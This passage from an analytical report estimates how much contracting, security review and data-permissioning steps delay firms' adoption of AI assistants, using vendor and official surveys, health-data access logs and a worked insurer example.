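The data owners also have to agree. The head of motor claims might agree in a day. The head of litigation has more reason to refuse, since a leaked legal opinion could lose the company a case and the summaries mostly help another department. Gartner (2024), a research firm, reported that companies increasingly asked their chief lawyers to sign off Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across a firm's emails and documents. It reported that the lawyers found it hard to approve Copilot with confidence without fully understanding the risks. Microsoft advises companies, based on its own rollout, to approach works councils early. These are the elected bodies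 that represent staff in countries such as Germany.

*Data residency* rules require an organisation to keep data in a particular country or region. An insurer using an AI product has to know where the model runs as well as where the supplier stores files, because the product sends text to the model. If a supplier initially runs its newest model only in American data centres, a European insurer may have to wait for it.

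Few sources measure the delays caused by data residency rules, but *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* describes one from medical research. A team in California asked a Canadian partner for data, and the Canadians believed that the USA Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law, ruled out the transfer. Approval took over six months and required the Canadian finance ministry's consent, while a straightforward application usually took the team two to three months. Countries that share a law can also interpret it differently. According to *User journeys in cross-European secondary use of health data*, Norwegian authorities applied the EU's rule against collecting more data than necessary by asking applicants for less detailed variables, while French authorities asked them to include fewer patients.

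IT then turns these decisions into access roles and sets up a log of which files the assistant opened and for whom. Someone has to test the roles with awkward cases, such as a handler who moved out of litigation last month. Some settings don't take effect immediately. In *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, Redmond (2026) tested rules to stop Copilot from using external email and had to wait days for some of them to work.

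### The salary file

Suppose that in 2019 someone in the insurer's finance department put a spreadsheet of everyone's pay on a shared site for an auditor, let anyone in the company open it, and then forgot about it. No other employees knew it was there, so none of them opened it. Seven years later the insurer buys a general AI office assistant that searches everything its user is allowed to open. A claims handler asks what senior handlers earn, and the assistant gives her their names and salaries.

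Copilot follows the permissions already set, as Schafer (2026) explains in *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot*. But it makes material easier to find for people whose access should have ended long ago, a problem called *oversharing*. The first chapter of Microsoft's own deployment guide is on governance.

Closing access to that one file takes a minute, but the insurer has to find all the others. Suppose a scan lists 600 sites that are open to all staff. Some hold the holiday policy or the letter templates that every handler uses, so instead of closing them all overnight with a script, IT asks each site's owner what to do. At ten minutes a site, that is 100 hours of work, which forty managers could finish in an afternoon. But some owners have left, and others don't answer for a month.

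A survey of 279 IT and security decision-makers by CoreView, which sells software for this clean-up, suggests that access reviews often stall. Of those surveyed, 63% said their organisations put off or limited the reviews because they took too long, and 46% had trouble getting employees to complete them.

The insurer can avoid some of the wait by hiding the doubtful sites from the assistant until someone has checked them, or by starting with a small group of trusted users. Either option makes the assistant less useful for a while.

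### How often permissions delayed Copilot

Gartner's surveys are the most independent evidence because Gartner doesn't sell permission software. *Copilot for Microsoft 365* (Goss, Cain and Roth, 2024) found that 60% of respondents were running pilots and only 6% had finished one and were moving to a large deployment. It also reported that oversharing and security concerns significantly affected deployments.

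A year later, *Gartner: Microsoft Copilot hype offset by ROI and readiness realities* (Moore, 2025) reported that 40% of 187 IT leaders surveyed were still piloting Copilot. Of those who had finished pilots, 5% were moving to a larger deployment that year. Gartner analyst Dan Wilson said that reducing the risks took significantly more effort than most organisations had planned for, partly because of oversharing. But he also said that most were waiting to see where Copilot made sense, and that its financial return was hard to show. Some of the delay therefore came from doubts about the product's value, which a better product might have settled.

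Companies that sell permission software report more dramatic figures. In July 2026, CoreView said that 66% of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential files. Yet ShareGate, another company in this market, found that 93% had deployed it fully or partly, according to HCAMag's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data*. IT Brief New Zealand puts full deployment in ShareGate's survey at 56%. Both companies' findings can be true, because a firm that delayed Copilot in 2024 may have it now, and giving it to fifty people counts as partial deployment.

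Many firms went ahead without fixing their permissions first. Schafer cites a survey of 327 American and British decision-makers by Syskit, also a vendor. In it, 76% said their organisations had deployed or piloted AI tools that read Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions beforehand, so at least 33% must have started without one. In ShareGate's survey, nearly one in three organisations had since experienced an AI-driven data exposure.

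*Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026) calls the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch "staggering". Microsoft's product may therefore have caused some of the early delay, along with its customers' untidy files.

Hardly anyone has published how long the delays lasted. *AI Progress Hits Pause* (Apostol, 2025) reports a survey of 775 business leaders by AvePoint, which sells data governance software. Over three-quarters of organisations had delayed deployments of generative AI by "up to a year", which could mean as little as three weeks. Respondents also named inaccurate output (68.7%), which a better model would help with, about as often as data security (68.5%). The surveys are good evidence that permissions often slowed the adoption of workplace assistants, but they don't show how long the delays typically lasted.

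### What agents add

An assistant that only answers questions can have the same document permissions as the employee using it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) recommends this approach, which means the organisation doesn't have to write its access rules again. Reusing permissions saves time, provided the employee's permissions were sensible to begin with.

Letting an agent borrow a user's permissions works less well when the agent can change records. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who connects an agent to a code-hosting service with a common type of access token. The token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository she can reach, though the task may need only two or three of them.

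An agent that works through claims overnight has no user whose permissions it can use, so it needs its own identity. The quickest solution is a service account, a login that IT creates for a program. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises against this because service accounts tend to have long-lived passwords and standing permissions that nobody reviews. It proposes an identity that expires within minutes and a digital pass that specifies the person the agent acts for, the task, the permitted actions, a budget and an expiry time. Someone at the insurer would have to set those limits for each kind of task.

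Permission to change records raises questions that read-only access doesn't. Insurers commonly require one employee to enter a new payee and another to approve the payment, so that no one can make a fraudulent payment alone. An AI agent with both rights would remove that protection. The finance department would have to review each of the agent's actions, and IT would need a way to undo its mistakes.

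Read access also becomes harder to set when other people will see what an agent writes. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output. If an agent reads the litigation files and writes a summary into the shared claim record, every handler can see the lawyers' opinion.

Agents can also pass work to other agents, so the insurer has to decide what happens when it withdraws permission from one of them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as another valid chain of permission leads to it.

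Firms have few settled standards for agent permissions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that identity systems built for human logins can't handle agents, and that each action needs its own authorisation. It notes that NIST, the American standards agency, launched its initiative on agent standards in February 2026. In mid-2025, 75% of the 360 IT application leaders surveyed by Gartner (2025) were piloting, deploying or had already deployed some form of agent. Only 13% thought their organisation had the right governance to manage agents, according to CIO Dive. These sources don't report how long the extra permissions work takes. That work will probably shrink once suppliers ship agents with sensible default roles.

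### What researchers have measured

The best measurements come from health research, where scientists have logged their own attempts to get records. The most useful log is in *Using deterministic record linkage to link ambulance and emergency department data* (Clark, Halter and colleagues, 2019). The researchers asked six English hospital trusts for emergency department records without patients' names, to match with ambulance records. From June 2015 to November 2016, they recorded every meeting and email and the time they spent on each.

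| Step | Median wait (weeks) | Median work by the research team (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by senior managers | 15 | 5 |
| Establishing which data exist, and in what format | 11 | 3 |
| Data-protection approval and agreement | 21 | 9 |
| Transferring the data | 10 | 3 |
| Cleaning and matching | 4 | 8 |
| Whole process | 69 | 28 |

The median times for the steps don't add up to the median for the whole process, which took from 37 to 97 weeks. The log didn't include the hospital staff's work, but even if they had spent ten times as long as the researchers, the total would be about eight weeks of full-time work in a 69-week wait.

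Senior approval took 3 to 20 weeks at the five of the six trusts that gave it in a single meeting. The sixth wanted separate approval at each of its sites, which took four meetings and 38 weeks.

Researchers in New Zealand also spent far more time waiting for data than working to get it. *Time and cost of linking administrative datasets for outcomes assessment* (Shahbaz, Harding and colleagues, 2025) describes their requests to eight government agencies for data on 859 people who had agreed to take part. Seven agencies approved, and one refused because it lacked the staff. The first data took an average of 304 days to arrive, with a median of 201 and a maximum of 854. The researchers logged about 25 hours of work for all the agencies, not counting legal review or weekly team meetings. Covid and a reform of the health system caused some of the delay.

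*UK research data resources based on primary care electronic health records* notes that published access times often run only until a committee approves the request, well before the researcher has any data. In Sweden, ethical review typically takes about three months, and the national statistics office then needs about six more to process the order, according to *Long-term electoral participation among Swedish survivors of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami*.

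Four more sources show how much the reported access time depends on what each one measured. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* surveyed users of dbGaP, an American genetic archive, and *Population Data BC* gives the average time for a Canadian data service. *The European Health Data Space in communicable diseases surveillance* covers a pilot across several countries. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* reports only the time committees took to decide on requests.

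| Data | What the figure covers | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| American genetic archive (80 users) | Application to data | Under 3 months for 37.5%, 3 to 4 months for another 37.5% |
| British Columbia health data | Request to access | 4 to 6 months on average |
| European pilot | Approval and access | 1 to 12 months |
| British dementia studies | Committee's response only | Median 28 days, mean 40 |

The dementia portal normally gives access within 24 hours of a completed agreement if the data are already loaded. The European pilot was slow in France, where two committees assessed the request one after the other.

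Getting permission to use data can take years even when one of the committees involved decides quickly. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to the creation of the new Health Data Research Service*, a British panel that advises on confidential patient data decided 99% of its 2024 applications within its 60-day target. But *Navigating data governance approvals to use routine health and social care data* describes a project that needed approvals from nine bodies. The process, which included a privacy impact assessment, took nearly three years of part-time work, 20 meetings and 225 emails. If nine bodies each took 60 days, the approvals would take about 18 months in sequence, but two months if all the bodies worked at once.

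Committees also have limited time. In a survey of data access committee members, *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* found that 37% of committees require all members to process a request, and 41% require a unanimous decision. Of the members surveyed, 71% said the work wasn't in their job description.

Researchers who have obtained data before don't always get it faster the next time. IJPDS (2026) describes a British study whose researchers needed 39 forms and two and a half years to get their data. When they reused the data for a second study, they needed 44 forms, and it took nearly two years to get the first approvals and another 18 months to get new or updated data.

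### How far these waits apply to firms

A company that gives an assistant access to its own files should usually be quicker than the researchers were. They were outsiders asking for a favour, and a hospital lost little by refusing. At the insurer, the chief executive can tell the head of litigation to decide within a week. The insurer also already holds the data and has a legal basis for handling claims. I therefore expect a typical firm to need far less than 69 weeks.

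The five NHS hospitals that installed the spinal-fracture tool are a closer comparison because they had bought a product to use on their own scans. Even the quickest waited five months for data approval. However, hospital records are unusually sensitive, and NHS trusts often insist on their own governance forms.

The finding that working time is a small share of the total probably applies more widely than the durations do. Private firms also have managers who approve data requests on top of their normal jobs, and a request that needs several approvals can wait for each one. An insurer with subsidiaries in five countries may resemble the six hospital trusts, whereas a small broker whose owner controls the only shared drive could arrange access in a morning.

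### Permission, data quality and integration

Some of what firms call data access problems are problems of data quality or technical integration, not permission. The insurer may let its assistant read every motor claim and then find that half the claims have the wrong policy number. Or the old claims system may have no way to send files to the assistant. *The State of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Cain, Goss and Roth, 2024) found that the value firms got from Copilot closely tracked how well they managed their information, so untidy records can limit a tool's value even after everyone has approved it.

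Clark and colleagues' log separates these causes better than most evidence. Across the six trusts, senior and data-protection approval took 215 of the 390 weeks, or 55%. Checking, transferring and matching the data took the rest. One trust took 43 weeks to establish what data it could supply. Trusts had to revise their files between one and nine times, often because they had put columns in the wrong order or marked missing entries with "NULL" instead of the specified "XXXX".

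A current AI model could fix errors like those in minutes, or write a program that accepts either format. It could also match inconsistent policy numbers and help connect an old system to a new one. The technical steps would still take some time, but the researchers spent only 16 hours on data availability across all six trusts, and most of those weeks went on waiting for someone to send the next file.

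Models can help with permission too, by drafting the impact assessment or listing files that look overshared. Someone still has to decide whether to include the litigation files, and take responsibility if they leak. *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions* proposes writing access conditions in a form that software can read, which could spare the committee from reviewing simple requests. The data owners would first have to agree on the conditions.

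Changing how data is shared can save more time than using a better model. *Leveraging Synthetic Data to Facilitate Research* describes 18 projects on England's national cancer registry in which researchers received anonymised totals instead of patients' records. The data provider added rules to the analysis code to hide identifying details. Releases took 14 days on average and at most 22. An insurer could similarly give managers totals, such as the number of claims involving whiplash, but an assistant for claims handlers would still need access to individual claim files.

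## What share of the total delay these steps explain

Suppose the insurer needs 12 weeks to agree a contract for its claims assistant and 8 weeks for the security review, and does both at the same time. Data permissioning takes another 10 weeks and can't start until both have finished. The claims handlers then need 20 weeks to learn the tool and work it into their routine. The insurer takes 42 weeks to get from request to routine use.

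One way to measure how much of that time was due to approval is to remove an approval step and estimate how much sooner the insurer would finish.

| Step removed | Weeks to routine use | Weeks saved | Share of the 42 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security review | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| Contracting | 38 | 4 | 10% |
| Data permissioning | 32 | 10 | 24% |
| Contracting and security review | 30 | 12 | 29% |
| All three | 20 | 22 | 52% |

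The insurer would still be waiting for the contract even if it skipped the security review, and it would still need 8 weeks for the review if there were no contract to negotiate. Project planners call the longest chain of dependent steps the *critical path*. A step off this path, such as the security review here, doesn't delay the finish.

The savings from removing each step alone add up to 14 weeks, but removing all three saves 22. The lawyers and the security team were both at work during the other 8 weeks, so the insurer saves that time only if it removes both contracting and security review. One way to divide the 22 weeks among the steps is to average what each saves over every order of removal. Removing contracting saves 4 weeks if security review is still in place and 12 if it is already gone, for an average of 8. Removing security review saves nothing if contracting is still in place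 and 8 weeks if it is already gone, for an average of 4. Removing permissioning always saves 10. These averages add up to 22, but removing security review alone would still save no time, despite its average of 4 weeks.

A security department can therefore work much faster without anyone getting the assistant sooner. If the insurer hired more analysts and halved the review to 4 weeks, the handlers would still start using the assistant on the same day.

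The share also depends on the starting date used to measure the delay. The 52% is a share of the time since the insurer's request, but the adoption lag starts when the AI system is released. If the insurer made its request a year after release, the lag would be 94 weeks, and the same 22 weeks of approval would be 23% of it. A long wait before the request seems to be common. *AI Adoption Research* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 3,500 firms that DSIT, the British government's technology department, ran between February and May 2025. Of the firms that had adopted AI tools, 71% had considered AI for about a year before deciding to deploy it, though they answered only to the nearest year.

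The insurer could also reduce the share by rearranging the work. If it gave the handlers the first 6 weeks of training while IT was still setting permissions, it would finish in 36 weeks, and removing all three approval steps would save 16 of those weeks, or 44%.

### Surveys of firms with AI projects

Estimating the share of time lost to these steps requires asking firms how long each step took and how long the whole project took. Most surveys record only whether a delay ever happened.

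The most detailed survey comes from Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, which questioned 152 IT and security leaders in April 2026 for Protegrity, a company that sells data protection software. *The State of AI Friction* (Steffen, 2026) reports that 82.9% agreed or strongly agreed that data security or compliance reviews had delayed moving AI projects into production. EMA then asked the 126 respondents who reported delays how long the delays had lasted.

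| Length of delay | Share of the 126 |
|---|---|
| Days | 4.8% |
| Weeks | 28.6% |
| 1 to 3 months | 37.3% |
| 4 to 6 months | 22.2% |
| 7 to 12 months | 4.8% |
| More than 12 months | 2.4% |

Using the midpoint of each range, and a guess of 15 months for the longest, gives an average delay of a little under three months. Counting the other 26 respondents as having no delay lowers the average to about two and a third months. That would be about a quarter of a nine-month project or an eighth of an eighteen-month one, but EMA didn't ask how long the projects took. It is also unclear whether respondents counted the whole review or only the time beyond what they had planned. If a review planned for six weeks took ten, one manager might have answered "weeks", meaning the extra four, while another might have counted all ten.

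Reviews can also reduce what an organisation launches, which measures of delay don't capture. In the same survey, 42.8% said security concerns frequently led them to deploy AI agents in a restricted form for valuable projects, and another 38.8% said this happened occasionally. If the insurer launches its assistant on time but without access to injury claims, its records show no delay, although the injury team is still waiting.

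Several other surveys from 2026 have high headline figures. *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers those by OneTrust and IBM, and *Enterprises forced to redesign AI projects due to token costs* (Gibson, 2026) covers Cloudera's. Two more appear in *81% of Enterprises Report AI Initiatives Delayed, Scaled Back, or Abandoned* (MarTech Series) and *The future of AI governance in 2026* (Zapier).

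| Sponsor and what it sells | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneTrust, governance software | 1,200 senior decision-makers at firms with revenue of $100 million or more | Governance requirements slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative in the past year | 96% |
| Zapier, automation software | 200 executives and practitioners | Governance constraints at least occasionally keep AI initiatives out of production | 93% |
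| Transcend, data permission software | 228 senior leaders at firms with 5,000 or more staff | Gaps in data permissions and governance delayed, shrank or ended AI initiatives | 81% |
| IBM, AI and governance software | 2,000 senior technology executives | AI adoption is outpacing their organisation's governance | 77% |
| Cloudera, data platforms | 525 IT leaders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa | Governance and compliance are the primary barrier to scaling AI | 75% |
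| Cloudera, data platforms | 1,500 IT leaders worldwide | Errors or unexpected model behaviour forced them to pull back a deployment | 98% |

OneTrust's 96% could arise even if governance slowed only 15% of AI projects. At that rate, a company with 20 projects would have a 96% chance of at least one delay, if delays were independent of each other. With five projects, the chance would be 56%. A high figure may therefore mainly reflect that big companies run a lot of AI projects. A company could also have answered "yes" because of a two-day delay, or a complication that caused no delay.

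In Cloudera's results, the same kind of question can support the opposite conclusion, that the models are to blame. The share who had pulled back a deployment because of errors was 98%, higher than any of the governance figures. Cloudera's question about the primary barrier is better, because respondents had to choose. But "governance and compliance" covers much more than approval, and scaling up usually comes after a company has approved its first use.

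The IBM figure suggests that reviews don't hold up all AI adoption. If adoption is running ahead of governance at three-quarters of large organisations, many AI tools there must be in use before reviewers have assessed them. In the same survey, 70% said business teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track.

All these sponsors sell something that should look more valuable if governance is a serious problem. A sponsor can influence which questions and answers a survey includes, even without making up results. EMA asked what kept AI projects from reaching production and offered seven answers, four of them about security, compliance or data access. Security reviews came top, chosen by 55.3% of respondents. None of the seven was that the AI's output wasn't good enough, so this question gives Steffen no basis for concluding that friction is a bigger problem than model quality. EMA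 also asked how valuable respondents would find "AI-ready data without roadblocks", with protection built into the workflow, and 91.5% said very or extremely valuable. Protegrity sells something close to this. In Lagonsin (2026), *Enterprise AI deployments slowed by security reviews*, Protegrity's head of product marketing says organisations that deal with this friction will be in a much stronger position.

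AvePoint's 2025 survey did include an answer about quality, and Apostol reported that inaccurate output tied with data security. So when respondents can choose either, security doesn't clearly rank above the models' own faults.

The answers also depend on who was asked. EMA spoke to IT and security leaders, who see every review but may see much less of what happens after launch, such as claims handlers not using a new tool for four months. Training managers would probably have said that training was the bottleneck.

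### Why most firms don't use AI

Official statistics come from agencies with no commercial interest in the results, and they include firms that never started an AI project. In these surveys, firms usually cite security and legal worries much less often than seeing no use for AI.

From November 2025 to February 2026, the US Census Bureau used a supplement to its regular business survey to ask businesses that didn't plan to use AI in the next six months why not. About 56% of American businesses had no such plans. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on that supplement, lists the most common reason as AI being "not applicable" to the business, followed by not knowing what AI can do.

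Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025) found much the same among 9,494 businesses and organisations. Statistik Austria (2026) gives Eurostat's 2025 EU figures as shares of all firms that don't use AI. The British figures below come from DSIT's survey.

| | Canada | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which firms | No plans to use AI within 12 months | All firms with 5 or more staff, users included | Firms with 10 or more staff that don't use AI |
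| See no use for it | 78.1% | 71% | 3% |
| Lack knowledge or skills | 11.3% | 60% | 10% |
| Privacy or data security | 8.1% | Not on the list | 7% |
| Law or regulation | 2.2% | 28% | 8% |
| Cost | 4.7% | 23% | 5% |

The EU's 3% seems to contradict the Canadian result because Eurostat asks for reasons only from firms that have considered using AI, and 86% of EU firms without AI had never considered it. In Canada, a bakery that has never thought about AI counts as seeing no use for it, while in the EU it would not be asked for its reasons.

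The same filter explains why European figures for privacy vary so much between reports. The Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI) gives a figure of about half, but only for firms that considered AI and don't use it. BCCI puts the firms that had considered AI at 11.1% of all EU enterprises, so only about 6% of all enterprises both considered AI and held back partly over data protection. Euronews reports a slightly higher figure for all businesses, based on a separate analysis of Eurostat's data.

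Smaller studies have broadly similar findings. IAW (2026), a German research institute, found that establishments in Baden-Württemberg with no plans for AI mainly said they had nothing to use it for. They also cited missing knowledge, incompatible structures, legal uncertainty and data protection. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a euro-area study in which firms that used AI little or not at all most often named a lack of skills as a reason, followed by data privacy, ethics and compatibility. Smaller firms were more likely to think AI was irrelevant to them.

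"No use for it" is a vague answer, though. A mid-sized retailer told DSIT's interviewers that it was hard to picture "what a real application of AI in a shop would be". Perhaps no product on sale would help that shop, in which case better AI might change the answer, or perhaps one would and nobody there has heard of it. In Canada, 7.6% of firms without plans to adopt AI said it wasn't mature enough yet, and only 1.5% said they had tried it and been disappointed. Some firms may also give this answer because of the approval process. A claims manager who has watched the security team refuse three tools may stop looking for uses, and would then truthfully tell a survey that she hadn't identified one.

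In DSIT's 100 follow-up interviews, most of the businesses said their doubts about trusting AI hadn't prevented or delayed its deployment, though some said worries about client data had stopped them. Very few had any internal policy on responsible AI use, so most can't have had much internal review to wait for.

DSIT asked 700 firms that already use AI what was keeping it from spreading across the whole organisation. The most common answer was a lack of skills (54%), while 26% cited unclear regulation, 23% cited data complexity and 2% cited concerns about confidentiality or data protection. No technical barriers were reported by 21%. Among large firms, 39% cited unclear regulation and 39% cited data complexity. These barriers are not the same as slow approvals, but both would give reviewers more work.

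The official figures cover why firms don't use AI, not how long adoption takes at firms that want it. Approval can be a minor reason for non-use across an economy and still take up half the adoption time at an insurer that has put in a request.

### Small firms and large firms

Small firms are well behind large ones in using AI, even though a plumbing business with four employees can buy an AI assistant in an afternoon. If approval steps were the main obstacle to using AI, small firms should be well ahead.

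| | All firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| United States, December 2025 to May 2026 | 17% to 20% | About 37% (250 or more staff) |
| Germany, 2026 | 37% | 73% (250 or more) |
| Finland, spring 2026 | 55% | 83% (100 or more) |

The American average comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the figure for large firms comes from Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The other figures are from Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026) and Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). In the EU, the gap grew from 24 to 38 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, according to AI World.

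This is good evidence that approval does not keep AI out of large firms altogether, but it is much weaker evidence about delay, for several reasons.

The surveys count a firm as a user if any part of it uses AI. A bank with 300 departments therefore counts once one of them gets a tool approved, even if the others are stuck in a queue for a year, while a plumber has only one decision to make. Among American firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

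Large firms also have more money and technical staff, as AI World points out, and more of the work that AI does well, such as writing reports. The kind of business matters at least as much as its size. In Canada, 31.5% of finance and insurance businesses planned to use AI within a year, compared with 5.7% of retailers. Banks and insurers face some of the strictest reviews, so a strong reason to want AI can evidently outweigh a slow approval process.

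Finally, the figures show who has AI on a given date, not how long they took to get it. An insurer might ask for an assistant in early 2024, spend a year approving it, and have it working by the summer of 2025, while a corner shop with no approval process never looks into AI. A survey that autumn would count the insurer as a user and the shop as a non-user, although approval delayed only the insurer. Amodei's remark that large companies adopt Claude Code many months after start-ups is therefore compatible with large companies being ahead overall, because he was comparing firms that wanted the same product.

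The American data contain one small hint in the other direction. Bonney and colleagues describe the pattern by firm size as J-shaped, which suggests the very smallest firms use AI slightly more than slightly larger ones. This could be because their owners need nobody's permission, or because they include many one- or two-person consultancies and software businesses. The survey received 117,000 responses, but the response rate was around 10%, which is another reason not to rely on small differences.

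The reasons large firms give for not using AI don't settle the question either. The software vendor Beeble published a table of Eurostat's 2025 results in which 9.31% of large firms cited privacy concerns, against 7.95% of all firms. Probably more than half of large EU firms already used AI, compared with a fifth of all firms, so the 9.31% comes from a much smaller group of non-users. Privacy concerns were therefore roughly twice as common among large firms without AI as among all firms without it. But the share citing a lack of expertise is higher among large non-users by nearly as much. The most likely explanation is that large firms have more often considered AI, and so have a reason to give.

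### Restrictions that employees report

Statistics about firms can miss employees who want to use AI but aren't allowed to. G2's interviews give some idea of how common such restrictions are. Half of the interviewees described a strict ban on putting sensitive data into public AI tools. Another 35% said staff could use only internal or approved tools, with technical controls to block the rest, and 15% described rules that allowed some use under conditions. One chief information officer said his organisation blocks anything not on its approved list. A head of engineering at another organisation had no means of blocking anything and relied on a policy and training.

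Employees with no part in AI governance might describe looser rules, or not know the rules. A ban is also different from a delay. If the insurer forbids its handlers to paste claimants' letters into a public chatbot but gives them an approved assistant on the same day, they lose no time. If the approved assistant takes 42 weeks to arrive, they have no AI tool for those letters until then, and the approval steps account for 22 of the 42 weeks.

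Some employees use AI without waiting for their firm to approve it. The Census Bureau found workers using AI for work tasks in 23% of American firms, more than the 18% of firms that used it in a business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* notes that this sometimes happens without formal adoption by the firm. In OneTrust's survey, a third of respondents had seen staff turn to unapproved AI because approved tools weren't available quickly enough. This is better evidence of delay than the 96%, because some staff minded the wait enough to work around it, but it doesn't show how long the wait was.

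### Rough shares by type of organisation

No source measures what share of the adoption lag approval steps account for, in any type of organisation. The closest evidence comes from the NHS chest-scan programme, where late contracts accounted for about two-thirds of the overrun against the planned schedule, rather than of the total adoption lag. Any estimated range for this share therefore has to combine measured durations with guesses.

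For a small firm buying an off-the-shelf tool, approval might take up to two weeks and learning to use the tool about three months. For a large private company, an estimate of three to six months for all the approval steps together seems reasonable if permissions don't go badly wrong, based on Vertice's average of 91 days for big contracts and Levelpath's 16 to 20 weeks for AI purchases. Training and reorganising the work might take another six to twelve months, but this is a guess because hardly anyone has timed it.

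The five hospitals that installed the spinal-fracture tool waited 5 to 13 months for data approval and another 7 to 12 months for the first scan. If we guess that buying the tool took six months and making it routine took another six, buying and approval would have taken 11 to 19 months and the other work 13 to 18.

| Organisation | Share of the time from request to routine use | Share if the request came a year after release |
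|---|---|---|
| Small firm, off-the-shelf tool | Up to 13% | Up to 3% |
| Large private company | 20% to 50% | 11% to 25% |
| Hospital using patient data | 38% to 59% | 27% to 43% |

For companies and hospitals, the low end of each range combines the shortest approval time with the longest time for other work, and the high end does the reverse. The calculation assumes that approval and other work don't overlap. Where they do, removing the approval steps would save less time.

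The ranking is more reliable than the numbers. Only strange assumptions would make approval a large share of the delay at a four-person firm, or a trivial share at a hospital that waits a year for permission to use its own scans. For large private companies, the estimates range from 11%, which would make approval a minor cause of delay, to 50%, which would make it the first thing a chief executive should examine to speed up adoption. That range is too wide to settle how much approval matters at these companies, which are the subject of most of the argument about procurement.

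The table also covers only organisations that made a request and completed the process. It leaves out firms that saw no use for AI, which are the majority in most countries, and projects that a review stopped. Neither group has a finishing date, which is needed to calculate a share of the delay.

### The records that would settle it

A researcher could replace most of these guesses with dated logs of each request, like the ones Clark and colleagues kept for hospital data. Finding the critical path requires logging when each step could have started, when it did start, when it finished, and which other steps had to come first.

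For the insurer's assistant, one line might record that the security team had everything it needed on 3 March, opened the file on 24 March, sent questions to the supplier on 26 March, got answers on 9 April and signed on 13 April. A researcher could see from those dates that the review spent three weeks waiting in the insurer's queue and two weeks waiting for the supplier, and that the security team's work and decision took only a few days. With a similar line for every step, she could set the duration of any combination of steps to zero and calculate the new finishing date, as in the 42-week example.

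The log would also need a clear end point. "Routine use" could mean that half of the handlers with a licence had used the assistant every week for a month. Without a shared definition, one company will stop counting the delay when it signs the contract and another when the last handler finishes training. If the insurer launches with restricted access, the log should record what was missing and when it arrived.

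The data should also include requests that failed or are still unfinished. Suppose a company files 100 requests in a year and a researcher looks only at the 60 that had finished by December. Her average will be too short because it leaves out the slowest requests, which are still waiting. Requests that someone withdrew after eight months of questions should also be counted.

Most large companies probably have nearly all of these dates. The purchasing system records the signature, the security team's ticketing system shows when a review opened and closed, the access system logs when permissions changed, and the AI product counts its users. The dates are in four systems, each with its own reference number, and nobody has had much reason to combine them. Vertice has the purchasing dates for many companies but no data on what happened afterwards, and AI suppliers can see only what happens after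 the sale, such as when customers start using a product.

Even perfect logs would show only what happened with the reviews in place, not how long adoption would have taken without them. If the insurer had skipped permissioning, the handlers might have needed longer than 20 weeks to trust an assistant that kept turning up files they shouldn't see. A group of companies could test the effect of the reviews by introducing the same tool in several subsidiaries at once, randomly choosing some for a lighter approval process, and comparing when routine use began.

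## Whether approval can be skipped or carried over

The insurer's 22 weeks of approval delay its first use of the claims assistant, but they needn't delay the next model. Suppliers often put a new model into a product their customers have already approved. Suppose an organisation applies for a product at time *t*, approval takes *L*, and the supplier releases a new model at time *r* under the same contract. The organisation's wait for that model is

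max(0, *t* + *L* − *r*).

The approval process ends at *t* + *L*. If the model comes out before then, the organisation waits for the rest of the process, and otherwise it doesn't have to wait.

An insurer that applied a year before a major release would finish its 22-week approval 30 weeks early and could use the model as soon as it came out. A competitor that applied on release day would wait 22 weeks. A hospital whose approval takes 18 months would still wait six months after the release, even if it had also applied a year early.

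The head start matters more when models come out often. Suppose a supplier releases a model every three months, and a firm with a six-month approval process applies on the day of the first release. If its approval covers later models, the firm waits six months for the first model, three for the second and no time for the rest, an average of just over a month across the first eight. If it had to repeat the process for each model, it would wait six months every time and always be two models behind.

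The new model is not always available under the old contract on release day, and the organisation does not always accept it without another review, though the formula assumes both.

### New models in business and government clouds

Many organisations get AI models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose cloud services they already use. In the ordinary business versions of these clouds, a new model usually arrives on the day of its release. InfoQ (2025) quotes Microsoft's chief executive announcing GPT-5 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and the Azure cloud on launch day. Microsoft added GPT-5.6 on 9 July, the day OpenAI released it to the public (Microsoft, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 and was available the same day on Google's cloud (Gerstenhaber, *Claude Fable 5*, 2026) and Amazon's (AWS News, *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 on AWS*, 2026). There can be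 a short delay. Microsoft first offered GPT-6 Astra through a limited programme on 3 September and had opened it to all customers by 14 September (Microsoft, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

The government versions of Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds have stricter controls, and models tend to reach them later.

| Model | Public release | Government cloud | Available there | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Microsoft | 12 August 2024 | 91 days |
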